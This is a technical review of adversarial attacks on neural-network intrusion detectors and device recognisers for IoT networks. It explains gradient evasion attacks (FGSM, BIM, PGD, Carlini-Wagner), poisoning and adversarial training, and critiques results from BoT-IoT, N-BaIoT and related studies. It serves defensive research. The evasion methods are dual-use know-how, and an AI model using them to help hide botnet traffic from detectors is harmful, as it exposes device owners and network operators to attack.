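# Adversarial attacks on deep neural networks that protect multi-device Internet of Things systems: accuracy, overfitting, energy and privacy

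## How neural networks protect connected devices, and how they are attacked

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of objects, from doorbells and thermostats to factory sensors, that exchange data over a network. Many of these devices run simple software, still have their factory password and receive few updates, so attackers take them over in large numbers. A botnet is a group of hijacked devices controlled by one operator. The best known, Mirai, flooded servers with traffic in 2016 and paralysed communications infrastructure along the US East Coast (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Unraveling Attacks in Machine Learning-based IoT Ecosystems*).

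Security software that relies on lists of known attacks misses new ones, so researchers have trained deep neural networks to monitor connected devices. A deep neural network is a chain of layers of simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. An adversarial attack is an attempt to make such a network fail or to extract information from it.

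Neural networks protect connected devices by detecting intrusions and recognising devices. An intrusion detector labels traffic as normal or as an attack, and sometimes identifies the kind of attack. A device recogniser identifies a device, or its make and model, from its traffic or signal, so that an operator can find vulnerable products or notice an impostor. Liu and colleagues point out that the two tasks are technically similar, since both involve collecting data, turning it into numerical features and training a classifier on them.

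### From a doorbell's packet to a label

*N-BaIoT* (Meidan, Bohadana and colleagues, 2018) is the source of one of the most widely used datasets in the field. In a laboratory, the researchers infected nine commercial devices, including a Danmini doorbell, with the botnets Mirai and BASHLITE. Whenever the doorbell sends a packet (a small unit of network data), the switch that connects the local network copies it to a monitoring computer.

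A single packet gives little evidence of an attack. A request to open a connection may be ordinary or one of millions in a flood, and a surveillance camera's video packets may all be legitimate even when a sudden irregularity in their timing suggests that someone is intercepting them. *Kitsune* (2018), which describes a detector for simple network routers, gives both examples. The monitoring software therefore describes each packet by the recent traffic around it. For every packet, it computes 23 statistics over each of five time windows, from a tenth of a second to a minute. Eight of the statistics describe the size of outgoing packets, four are packet counts, three describe the delays between packets, and eight relate outgoing to incoming traffic. The resulting 115 numbers form one record.

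Storing every packet for a minute would take too much memory, so *Kitsune* keeps only running totals for each stream of traffic: a weight w, a sum LS and a sum of squares SS. When a packet of size x arrives t seconds after the previous one, the software multiplies all three totals by 2^(−λt), then adds 1, x and x² to them. A larger λ makes older packets lose weight faster. The mean is LS/w, and the standard deviation is the square root of SS/w − (LS/w)². Suppose the doorbell sends 200 bytes and, one second later, 1,000 bytes, with λ = 1. The older packet counts for half, so w is 1.5 and LS is 1,100. The mean is 733 bytes instead of the plain average of 600, and the standard deviation is 377. One extra packet shifts the counts, means and deviations in all five windows at once, so an attacker who can only send packets cannot set the 115 numbers one by one.

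The record then enters the network. In a fully connected network, each unit multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. *Towards a robust, effective and resource efficient machine learning technique* (Zakariyya, Kalutarage and Al-Kadri, 2023) uses a fully connected network with a single output. The record is classified as "benign" if that output is above a chosen threshold and as an "attack" otherwise.

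That design needs labelled examples of attacks. Meidan and colleagues avoided this by using an autoencoder, a network that compresses the 115 numbers to about 29 and then tries to rebuild the original. They trained it only on normal traffic, so a large rebuilding error suggests that the device is doing something new. The alarm threshold for the doorbell was an error of 0.042. Judging records one at a time wrongly flagged roughly 5 to 7% of normal ones, so the detector took a majority vote over consecutive records, 82 of them for the doorbell. Across the nine devices it caught every attack, in 174 milliseconds on average, and wrongly flagged 0.7% of normal traffic. These results are strong, but the botnets ran their usual scans and floods, and nobody had adapted them to the detector. To evade the doorbell's detector, an attacker would have to make at least 41 of the 82 records look normal.

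### Cloud, gateway or device

The same neural network can run in three places. A cloud data centre has ample computing power but adds delay and depends on the connection. A gateway, which connects a home's or factory's devices to the internet, is closer and can monitor all of them at once. Running the network on the device itself saves bandwidth and time, but the hardware is weakest there.

Meidan and colleagues decided against running the detector on the device itself because manufacturers might never install one, owners cannot add software to many products, and the extra computation could harm the device's own function. Small networks can now realistically run on gateways. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) describes a detector with 8-bit weights on a Siemens industrial gateway with four processor cores and 2 GB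 of memory.

The word "edge", common in this literature, covers very different hardware. *A Deployment-Aware Feasibility Framework for Machine Learning-Based IoT Intrusion Detection* (Nawasra and Abualkibash, 2026) lists 4 to 32 GB of memory for edge devices, which fits a small computer with an AI accelerator. Zakariyya and colleagues, citing earlier work by Zandberg and others, give the limits of a typical constrained device as 32 to 128 KB of working memory and 256 to 512 KB of flash, the permanent storage that holds its program. The smallest edge device in the first range has over thirty thousand times the working memory of the largest constrained device.

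Each saved autoencoder in the N-BaIoT experiment took up 172 kB. That would fit in such a device's flash alongside everything else stored there, but not in its working memory. *SIDE* (2026), a paper on detecting impostor sensors, lists the usual ways to shrink a network: pruning (removing weights), clustering (letting weights share values) and quantisation (storing weights as small integers).

### What changes when the data come from many devices

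Multi-device data are traffic or sensor records from several different devices, used to train one shared model or one model for each device. The first difficulty is that normal behaviour differs from product to product. Meidan and colleagues trained nine separate autoencoders to handle this. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026), a later paper on botnet detection across datasets, points out that with this approach every new device needs its own training and the models do not carry over to unseen kinds of device.

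The amount of data per device is also uneven. In N-BaIoT, the thermostat supplied 13,113 normal records and the baby monitor 175,240. Despite the extra data, the baby monitor had the highest false alarm rate of the nine devices, probably because its intercom, motion and sound detection and several other sensors gave it the most varied normal behaviour. Attack types are just as unevenly represented, and Singhal and Kumar (2026), in *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things*, list severe class imbalance as one of the persistent problems with industrial datasets.

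The set of devices also changes. Employees and visitors bring their own wearables into an office network, and the traffic from a device that stays may still change. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) lists firmware versions, user routines and cloud services among the things that alter traffic.

In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) measured how well a fixed model kept recognising devices over two years. They trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees, not a neural network) to recognise 21 device types from 22 traffic statistics, using three months of data from late 2021, and then left it unchanged. Recognition began to decline around the middle of 2022. It held up throughout for six device types, worsened for eleven,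 and declined and then recovered for four. Weekly retraining removed almost all of the loss, but it required labels for about 33,000 new records a week. Defenders therefore have to expect errors even when there is no attacker, and these errors can make a real attack harder to notice.

### The attacker

A claim that a detector is "robust" means little unless it specifies the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes attackers by their goals, what they know and what they can access.

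An attacker may want to disrupt the service, cause wrong outputs or extract private information. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge and might know, for example, which statistics the detector computes. An attacker's access can mean control over the training data, the model or the inputs it receives after training, or only the ability to query the model.

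Four kinds of attack recur in work on connected devices:

- **Evasion** alters the inputs to a model already trained: a botnet operator pads and delays the packets of a flood until the doorbell's record looks normal.
- **Poisoning** corrupts the training data, labels or updates: malware already on a camera when it joins the network teaches the detector that botnet traffic is normal for that camera.
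- **A sponge attack** raises energy use or delay and leaves the error rate alone: a sender crafts records that force a battery-powered sensor to do far more computation for each decision.
- **A privacy attack** extracts information about the training data or the model: someone with access to a detector's outputs works out that a certain household's traffic helped to train it.

Meidan and colleagues guarded against poisoning by recording normal traffic immediately after installing each device, which helps only if the device arrives clean.

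White-box attacks mostly test the worst case, since few real attackers have the model's weights, but they are also convenient to compute. Training uses gradients, which indicate how a small change to each weight would alter the error. An attacker with the weights can calculate the same thing for each input number, and gradient attacks use this information. An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate, a copy that imitates the target, and hope that inputs prepared on the copy also deceive the original. Repeated querying is riskier against a security system than against an ordinary online service because, according to *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks*, the probing itself may trigger an alarm, which limits how many attempts an attacker can make.

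Network data also limit the changes an attacker can make. An image remains valid when every pixel changes slightly, but no real traffic could produce a record with a negative packet count or a mean that contradicts its own total. Vassilev and colleagues cite two network security studies in which methods borrowed from continuous data, such as images, produced impossible records like these. An attack that changes only the numbers in a record, called a feature-space attack, shows that the neural network has a weakness but not whether anyone could exploit it by sending packets.

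### Measuring success and failure

Suppose that a detector labels 1,000 records, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Labelled "attack" | Labelled "normal" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack records (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Normal records (900) | 45 | 855 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, here 935 of 1,000, or 93.5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of attacks that the detector catches, 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.71. The false alarm rate is the share of normal records that set off an alarm, 45 of 900, or 5%. Device recognition has many labels instead of two, so researchers often compute F1 for each device and average the results. This "macro" F1 gives a smart plug that sends little traffic the same weight as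 a camera that sends a lot.

If an attacker alters the attack records so that 60 of the 80 detected ones pass as normal, recall falls from 80% to 20%. Accuracy falls only from 93.5% to 87.5%, because the 900 normal records have not changed. A detector that labelled every record normal would catch no attacks but still be 90% accurate, because 90% of the records in this dataset are normal. Studies of evasion usually report both clean accuracy, measured on unaltered inputs, and adversarial accuracy, measured on perturbed ones. The difference between the two can understate the damage, as it does here, and it matters which records the attacker perturbed.

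A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training data that do not hold for new data. The generalisation gap measures this as accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data. Meidan and colleagues tried to limit overfitting by stopping training once the error on a second set of normal traffic stopped falling. Attempts to correct uneven class sizes can make overfitting worse. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* warns that duplicating the few distinct examples of a rare class may lead a model to memorise them, while discarding records from the common class can leave too little to learn from.

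Nine cases address these questions. *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks* (2019) tests how far gradient attacks lower the accuracy of a botnet-traffic classifier. Data from the nine household devices in N-BaIoT show how informative accuracy is when most records are attacks. Work on perturbations that obey the rules of network traffic tests whether a real sender could achieve the same effect. *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting* (2022) examines attacks on device recognition instead of intrusion detection. Trials on unfamiliar devices and networks test for overfitting, and experiments on microcontrollers examine whether small-integer weights change a network's resistance to attack. Other measurements show how much energy defences and sponge attacks use. Membership inference tests whether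 a trained model reveals whose records it was trained on. Federated learning, in which devices share model updates instead of data, raises the same privacy question and the further problem of dishonest participants.

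## A botnet-traffic classifier under gradient attacks: the BoT-IoT experiment

In 2019, Olakunle Ibitoye, Omair Shafiq and Ashraf Matrawy of Carleton University tested how three gradient attacks affect a neural network that classifies botnet traffic. To their knowledge, their paper, *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks*, was the first to try adversarial inputs on a deep-learning intrusion detector in an IoT setting. A year earlier, Zheng Wang had shown that such inputs could cut a similar network's accuracy from 93% to 24% on NSL-KDD, an old dataset of conventional network traffic. The Carleton researchers found a similar fall with IoT traffic, from 95.1% to between 18% and 31%.

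### The data and the two networks

The Cyber Range Lab at UNSW Canberra built the BoT-IoT dataset by simulating a network of IoT devices, attacking it and collecting over 72 million traffic records. Ibitoye and colleagues used a reduced version with about 3.6 million records and the ten features that the dataset's makers had rated best. These include the mean, minimum and maximum duration of traffic records, the packets per second in each direction, and the number of packets per address. The neural network had to give each record one of five labels: normal, denial of service (DoS), distributed denial of service (DDoS), reconnaissance or theft. A DoS attack floods a target from one machine, and a DDoS attack floods it from many. Reconnaissance means scanning for weak points, and theft means stealing data.

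| Class | Test records | Share of test set |
|---|---:|---:|
| DDoS | 385,309 | 52.5% |
| DoS | 330,112 | 45.0% |
| Reconnaissance | 18,163 | 2.5% |
| Normal | 107 | 0.015% |
| Theft | 14 | 0.002% |

The training set had similar proportions, with 370 normal records. (The paper lists 13,201,485 DoS records for training, several times the size of the whole reduced dataset, so the number probably has one digit too many.)

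The detector had ten inputs, three hidden layers of 16 units each, and five outputs, for a total of about 800 adjustable numbers. Stored at 8 bits each, they would take up less than 1 kB. Its units used the common ReLU function, which replaces negative sums with zero.

The researchers also built a "self-normalising" network of the same size. Its units use a different function, SELU, which increases positive sums slightly and curves negative ones towards a lower limit of about −1.76. This is meant to keep each layer's outputs at a mean near 0 and a variance near 1, which makes training more stable.

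The researchers ran white-box evasion attacks against both networks. The attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as a success.

### From the gradient to the attack

Training lowers a loss J(θ, x, y), which measures how badly a network with weights θ labels a record x whose true label is y. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the record to raise the loss. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) gives the usual formulation, in which the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes the network label x + δ differently from x, while keeping the size of δ within a budget ε. Most studies measure size by the largest change to any single feature, so no feature may change by more than ε.

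For small changes, the loss behaves almost like a straight line:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for feature i, the rate at which the loss rises as that feature grows. The attacker can choose each change separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is to raise the feature by the full ε, and if it is negative, to lower it by ε. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

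x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

It needs only one gradient calculation per record and raises the loss by about ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|.

Many small changes can have a large effect when they add up. Take a simple detector that multiplies each of 115 features by a weight, adds the results to get a score and reports an attack if the score is above zero. Suppose the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.1 and the attacker may move each feature by 0.05. Moving one feature shifts the score by only 0.005 on average, but moving every feature in the direction that lowers the score shifts it by 115 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.575. An attack record with a score of 0.4 ends up at −0.175 and passes as normal. If the attacker chose each direction at random, the changes would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.05.

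With the BoT-IoT classifier's ten features, the same weights and step would also move the score by just 0.05, so the number of inputs cannot explain the collapse in accuracy. Either the network is very sensitive to some features or the researchers allowed large changes to the inputs. They do not report ε, the limit on those changes.

FGSM trusts the straight-line approximation over the whole distance, although a neural network's loss is curved. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

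xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

The clipping keeps every feature within ε of its original value. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a feature that starts at 0.40 can rise to 0.43 in three steps but no higher, though it can fall again if its gradient changes sign.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works the same way. After each step, it moves the record to the nearest point within the budget, which amounts to clipping when the budget applies to each feature separately. Unlike the previous method, PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and it is often run from several such points so that it is less likely to get stuck at a poor local optimum.

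The Carlini-Wagner attack, which Ibitoye and colleagues did not use, searches for the smallest change δ to an input x that produces a wrong label. It minimises ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f is positive while the correct label still scores highest, and c sets the weight of producing a wrong label relative to keeping the change small. The attack tries several values of c and keeps the smallest change that works. Because it sets no fixed limit on the size of δ, accuracy under this attack means little unless researchers also report how large the changes were.

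All four are feature-space attacks. *The Evolving Security of the Internet of Vehicles*, a survey of attack detection in connected cars, considers an altered input feasible only if it is still a valid message.

### What the fall in accuracy means

FGSM reduced the ReLU network's accuracy from 95.1% to 24%, BIM to 18% and PGD to 31%. Under all three attacks, the network was less accurate than a program that labelled every record "DDoS", which would score 52.5% on this test set however the records were perturbed.

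But the measure is a poor guide to security. DDoS and DoS records make up 97.5% of the test set, and they differ mainly in how many machines send the flood. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network labels a DDoS record "DoS", but the operator still receives an alarm about a flood. The network probably confused the two even without an attacker. An accuracy of 95.1% means about 36,000 errors, and only 18,284 test records belong to the three small classes, so at least 17,000 of the errors were flood records. An operator would most want to know how many attack records the perturbations turned into "normal" ones, but Ibitoye and colleagues do not report this.

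The experiment shows even less about false alarms, because mislabelling all 107 normal records would have lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.015 percentage points.

The features are another problem, because the paper's list includes a row identifier and each record's start time. The list has eleven entries but the text mentions ten features, so the row identifier may not have been an input. If either was an input, the network could have learnt when the laboratory ran each attack instead of what the attack looks like. A gradient attack would also alter the row identifier as freely as any other input, although a botnet operator cannot change it because the defender's software assigns it.

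The order of the three results is odd too. With the same budget, an attack of many small steps should normally do at least as much damage as a single step, yet PGD left accuracy seven points higher than FGSM did. Ibitoye and colleagues describe their PGD as having no random start, which makes it practically the same algorithm as BIM. Since BIM cut accuracy to 18% and PGD only to 31%, their settings must have differed. Ten steps of 0.005, for example, can never use more than half of a budget of 0.1. PGD was therefore probably badly tuned, and a well-tuned version might have pushed accuracy below 18%. So the experiment may understate how easily the network makes mistakes, but it also overstates how much they matter, because it counts confusion between the two kinds of flood as an error.

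Similar doubts apply to the paper's comparison of the two networks. The self-normalising network was less accurate on clean data but more robust to the attacks. Ibitoye and colleagues left the reason to future work. The difference may be a real advantage of SELU, but an attack too weak to do the most damage possible to one network may also have been too weak for the other, and a single dataset is not enough to tell.

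They also found that normalising the features (bringing them to a common scale) raised clean accuracy but made both networks easier to attack. This may only be an effect of the units. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1,000 packets per second and is scaled to the range from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 corresponds to a change of 100 packets per second. Without scaling, the same ε corresponds to 0.1 packets per second, so the attack is a thousand times weaker. The paper does not mention adjusting for this. On this evidence, I would not advise leaving features unscaled.

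### Newer datasets and the figures in reviews

Later experiments confirm that gradient attacks greatly reduce accuracy, but their results differ on which models lose the most. *Adversarial Attacks in IoT* (2025) used IoT-23, a dataset of normal and malicious device traffic, with features scaled from 0 to 1. Its file held 1,048,575 records, exactly the number that fit in an Excel sheet below the header row, so a spreadsheet program may have cut off the rest. Forty PGD steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.03 reduced a neural network's accuracy from 69% to 32%. A decision tree fell from 77% to 52%, and a support vector machine, which places the boundary between classes as far as possible from both, fell from 74% to 55%. By these figures, the support vector machine lost less accuracy than the decision tree and finished higher, although the paper names the decision tree as the most robust model.

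*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports almost the opposite for tree-based models. An FGSM step of 0.01 reduced a random forest from 99.98% to 26.8%. With a step ten times as large, a convolutional network (which slides small filters along its input) still reached 49.5%, and an LSTM, a network designed for sequences, reached 51.3%. PGD was stronger than FGSM against both neural networks, which is expected in theory but was not seen in the BoT-IoT experiment.

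Trees may behave so differently because their outputs change in jumps. A tree compares a feature with a threshold, so a small change either flips that comparison or has no effect, and there is no gradient to follow. The attacker has to use gradients from another model, and the choice of that model can alter the attack's result. Scaling also matters because a small ε can represent a large change in traffic. If the largest transfer in a dataset is 1 GB, a step of 0.01 on the scaled feature means 10 MB, which could move nearly every ordinary record across the same threshold.

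Reviews published in 2026 report an even wider range of losses. Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, examined 50 studies. At the low end, an attack on only the most influential features lowered a random forest's score by 6 percentage points. At the high end, FGSM and BIM reduced a detector's score from about 98.7% to 0.03%. The 0.03% figure appears to come from a 2021 paper by Perales Gómez and colleagues on anomaly detectors in industrial control systems. A variant of the attack that altered only selected features reduced the score to 14%.

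The review also highlights a fall from 95–99% to 30–40% in "SIEM systems", a term for software that collects security alerts. The figure seems to come from a 2023 paper by Asef and colleagues about SIEMS, a "secure intelligent energy management system", and the review elsewhere lists the same three attacks alongside sensor and weather data from a small power grid. If that is the source, the figure does not concern intrusion detection.

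Singhal and Kumar quote a result that is closer to the BoT-IoT experiment and attribute it to a 2025 paper by Awad, Zakaria and Hassan. A neural intrusion detector's accuracy fell from 98.11% on clean data to 54% under FGSM, 45% under BIM and 36% under Carlini-Wagner, with the stronger attacks lowering it more, as expected.

An average of these losses would be meaningless, because the studies use different data and models, and some define ε differently or leave it out. Alsaidlani and colleagues therefore do not calculate one. Half of the 28 attack studies in their review assume only a white-box attacker, while 21% assume only a black-box one. Alsaidlani and colleagues treat the near-total failures as an upper bound on what an attacker with full access to the model could do.

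### Training on perturbed records

The most common defence is adversarial training, which turns the attack into part of the training process. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small even after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

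The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause within the allowed perturbations. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with an attack such as PGD. For each batch of records, the program perturbs the records against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to label the perturbed records correctly. It attacks the next batch using the new weights. With a 40-step attack, each adjustment takes about 41 gradient calculations instead of one, so the defence uses much more energy. The network can also overfit to the perturbed records.

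Many IoT studies use a simpler procedure in which they generate one fixed set of adversarial records, add it to the training data and train again. Sheikh, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Defending the Defender*, did this with 461,043 network records from the TON_IoT dataset, each with 43 input features. They produced 400,000 adversarial records with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates records from random numbers and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The models classified traffic only as attack or normal.

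| Training data | Test | Random forest | Neural network | LSTM |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real | Real records | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Real | Evasion test with generated records | 61% | 43% | 57% |
| Real and generated | Real records | 65% | 65% | 67% |
| Real and generated | Real and generated records | 96% | 80% | 98% |

The neural network's accuracy fell from 98% to 43% on the generated records, and retraining raised it to 80%. The generator made these records from noise, not by altering real attacks. It has 44 outputs, which matches the 43 features plus the label, so it seems to have invented the labels too. With two possible answers, 43% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The result shows that the network could not reliably classify the generated records, but it does not show that an attacker could hide real traffic.

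The recovery is even more doubtful. In the third row, Sheikh and colleagues report a precision of 42%, a recall of 65% and an F1 of 51% for both the random forest and the neural network. A model that assigned every record to the same class would produce these averages if 65% of the records belonged to that class (precision, for example, would be 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%). After training on the mixture, both models had apparently stopped distinguishing attacks from normal traffic in the real data.

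The paper presents that row as the result of a poisoning attack and the last row as the result of the defence. But both rows have the same training data and the same training time for the neural network, 32 minutes and 23 seconds, so they probably describe the same network. If the final test used 30% of each set, as the paper describes, an accuracy of 80% could combine 65% on real records with about 97% on generated ones. In that case, the network would have learnt to recognise the GAN's output and lost its ability to detect attacks. This calculation does not work for the other two models, which could not have exceeded about 82% on the mixture, so some detail of the tests must have differed between the rows. Either way, the 80% is not good evidence that retraining restored detection.

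Other results are more encouraging, at least against attacks like those used in training. Alsaidlani and colleagues put the typical gain in accuracy under attack at 4 to 15%. They cite one study, also on TON_IoT, in which adversarial training raised a network's accuracy under FGSM and PGD from 93.7% to 97.9% for perturbation budgets up to 0.15. The protection tends to weaken as perturbations grow. A smart-meter model trained with added noise kept 92% accuracy under moderate perturbations but only 84 to 86% when they reached 0.2.

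Carlini-Wagner attacks are harder to defend against. Singhal and Kumar cite a study in which an adversarially trained detector reached 98.70% accuracy under FGSM and 98.68% under PGD, but only 71.56% under Carlini-Wagner. Their summary table lists these figures as recovered accuracy beside the losses reported by Awad and colleagues, but the two sets of figures come from different papers, so no single model fell from 98.11% to 36% and then recovered to 71.56%. The attacks are also hard to compare, because Carlini-Wagner has no fixed limit on how much it changes the input and may have made larger changes than those the detector had trained on. If allowed changes of any size, it should defeat almost any detector, so the 71.56% must depend on where the researchers stopped the search.

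Retraining can also damage performance on ordinary traffic. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) retrained several industrial detectors on records designed to manipulate their false positive rate. Every retrained version labelled those records correctly, but one detector, which combined convolutional and LSTM layers, fell to about 52.2% accuracy when adversarial records made up only 5% of the retraining data. Results were slightly better for ransomware and fingerprinting (probing a device to identify its software), but precision fell by 46% for password attacks and by 99% for port scans, so that almost none of the port-scan alarms were correct.

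## Nine household devices: reading accuracy when attack records dominate

The BoT-IoT classifier lost most of its accuracy under gradient attacks, but a detector that Zakariyya and colleagues described in 2023 lost hardly any. On data from nine household devices and two other networks, its accuracy with the standard settings stayed above 80% under FGSM, PGD and random noise. It also remained accurate when half of the training labels were flipped. Judging by the published tables, the network probably labelled nearly every record "attack", an explanation that Zakariyya and colleagues do not consider. Perturbations cannot fool a detector that always gives the same answer, but such a detector is useless because it cannot distinguish attacks from normal traffic.

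### What the nine devices recorded

N-BaIoT covers two doorbells, a thermostat, a baby monitor, four security cameras and a webcam, according to *Ensemble averaging deep neural network for botnet detection*. Its 7,062,606 records include ten kinds of attack, which *Using Embedded Feature Selection and CNN for Classification on CCD-INID-V1* divides equally between two botnets, BASHLITE and Mirai. BASHLITE scans for vulnerable devices, sends junk data, floods its target in two ways, and combines junk data with opening a connection. Mirai also scans for vulnerable devices, and it floods its target with four kinds of packet. The Ennio doorbell and the Samsung webcam have no Mirai records.

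*Emulation-Based Dataset EmuIoT-VT for NIDS in IoT Systems* notes that the dataset comes without exact counts of malicious and normal traffic. This makes its imbalance easy to overlook. Zakariyya and colleagues give counts for each device, and attacks make up 92.1% of the combined total. That total is 8,515 records short of the official one, which makes almost no difference to the share. The imbalance probably arises because every packet produces a record and a flood sends packets much faster than a doorbell in ordinary use. In a real home, normal traffic would dominate most of the time.

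The mix also depends on which records a study selects. *Detecting Compromised IoT Devices Using Autoencoders with Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2024) used only seven of the devices and only the scan attacks. Meidan, Bohadana and colleagues (2018), in *N-BaIoT Dataset to Detect IoT Botnet Attacks*, describe testing each autoencoder on a third of the device's normal records and all of its attack records. For the Danmini doorbell, attacks make up 98.3% of that test set. This did not distort their results, because they reported the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, and neither depends on the mix.

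### Training the network to use less memory

Zakariyya and colleagues wanted a detector for devices with little memory. For most of the datasets, they used a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 128 units, which has 64,000 weights when there are 115 inputs. They trained one version normally and an "efficient" version with a penalty on its weights and smaller batches of data.

The penalty, called weight elimination, adds this term to the training loss:

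E = λ · Σ (w²/w₀²) / (1 + w²/w₀²)

The sum runs over all weights w, and λ multiplies it to set the strength of the penalty. Both λ and the threshold w₀ were 0.01. A weight of 0.001 adds about 0.01 to the sum, a weight of 0.01 adds 0.5 and a weight of 0.1 adds 0.99. The sum therefore roughly counts the weights that are well above the threshold. Training can lower the sum by pushing small weights towards zero, but shrinking a large weight slightly barely changes it. Most weights started out large, since the program drew them at random between 0 and 1.

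The printed algorithm raises λ and saves the efficient model only if the loss with the penalty is no greater than the loss without it. The penalty is never negative, so this condition could hold only if every weight were zero. The actual program presumably makes some other comparison, perhaps with the loss from an earlier pass through the data.

Micro-batching reduces the memory needed for training. If a batch holds 128 records, as seems likely, the program splits it into four micro-batches of 32 and keeps the intermediate results of only 32 records at a time. Adding up the gradients from the four micro-batches gives the same update as processing the whole batch at once.

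Reported memory use in testing fell by between 54% (the Philips baby monitor) and 78% (the Ennio doorbell) on the household devices, and by 98.8% on WUSTL, a dataset from a simulated industrial system. The two versions had the same accuracy to two decimal places on every dataset.

The savings in testing are hard to explain, however, because both versions have the same layers and a stored weight takes up the same space whether it is large or small. Micro-batching affects training, so the difference in testing may come from how the programs handled or measured memory. For the Provision PT-737E camera, the paper's tables imply three different savings of 57%, 79% and 4%. The 4% figure may be a copying error. *Robust, effective and resource efficient deep neural network for intrusion detection* (Zakariyya, Kalutarage and Al-Kadri, 2022), an earlier version of the work, lists 1.320 as both the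 ordinary network's test time in seconds and its memory use in megabytes.

All these measurements come from a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. Even the lowest memory use during testing, 0.54 MB, is over four times the 128 KB of working memory in the largest constrained devices.

### Accuracies that match the base rates

The table compares the accuracies that Zakariyya and colleagues reported with base rates calculated from their record counts. The base rate is the share of records in the largest class, so it is also the accuracy of a program that always answers with that class.

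| Dataset | Base rate | Accuracy, both networks | Ordinary network under PGD | Efficient network under PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Danmini doorbell | 95.13% | 95.11% | 93.99% | 94.57% |
| Ecobee thermostat | 98.43% | 93.36% | 92.97% | 93.36% |
| Ennio doorbell | 89.00% | 88.94% | 88.90% | 88.89% |
| Philips baby monitor | 84.05% | 84.08% | 80.81% | 83.54% |
| Provision PT-737E camera | 92.50% | 92.52% | 91.10% | 91.47% |
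| Provision PT-838 camera | 88.11% | 88.07% | 84.75% | 86.70% |
| Samsung webcam | 86.10% | 86.07% | 83.12% | 85.32% |
| SimpleHome 1002 camera | 94.60% | 94.65% | 92.05% | 92.71% |
| SimpleHome 1003 camera | 97.70% | 97.72% | 97.24% | 97.28% |
| Kitsune (Mirai traffic) | 84.08% | 84.09% | 70.45% | 80.18% |
| WUSTL | 93.30% | 94.26% | 94.26% | 94.26% |

In nine of the eleven datasets, accuracy is within about 0.06 percentage points of the base rate. Random sampling can account for that difference, because the researchers tested on a random 20% of each dataset, and the share of attacks in such a sample typically differs from the share in the full dataset by 0.03 to 0.11 points. A program that labelled everything "attack" would have produced the same results on these nine datasets.

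The thermostat and WUSTL do not fit this pattern. For the thermostat, the network scored five points lower than that program would have. On WUSTL, where most records are normal, it scored about one point higher than a program that labelled everything "normal". It could have done this by catching 14% of the attacks with no false alarms. But the efficient network's accuracy on both datasets stayed exactly the same under every evasion attack, which would be odd for a working detector. The test sets may have had a different mix of records from the full datasets.

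### Evidence from the attacks

The Kitsune results are the most revealing because they include precision and recall. Under FGSM, the efficient network with its numbers stored at 16 bits had an accuracy of 84.09%, a precision of 0.8409 and a recall of 1.0000, so it caught every attack. With every attack caught, accuracy can equal precision only if the network labels almost no normal records correctly, so nearly all of the roughly 24,300 normal test records must have set off false alarms. Because the figures are rounded, up to about half a percent of those records could have been labelled correctly.

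The same table makes it possible to work out the false alarm rate under the other attacks:

| Attack on Kitsune data | Network | Attacks labelled "attack" | Normal records labelled "attack" |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PGD | Efficient | 100% | about 100% |
| PGD | Ordinary | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| Random noise | Efficient | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Random noise | Ordinary | 89.1% | 88.9% |

In each case, a normal record was about as likely as an attack record to set off an alarm, so random guessing could do equally well. These figures alone do not prove that the detector failed on clean data, since perturbing records can make a working detector raise false alarms. But the efficient network's accuracy on clean Kitsune data was also 84.09%, so the perturbation did not add errors.

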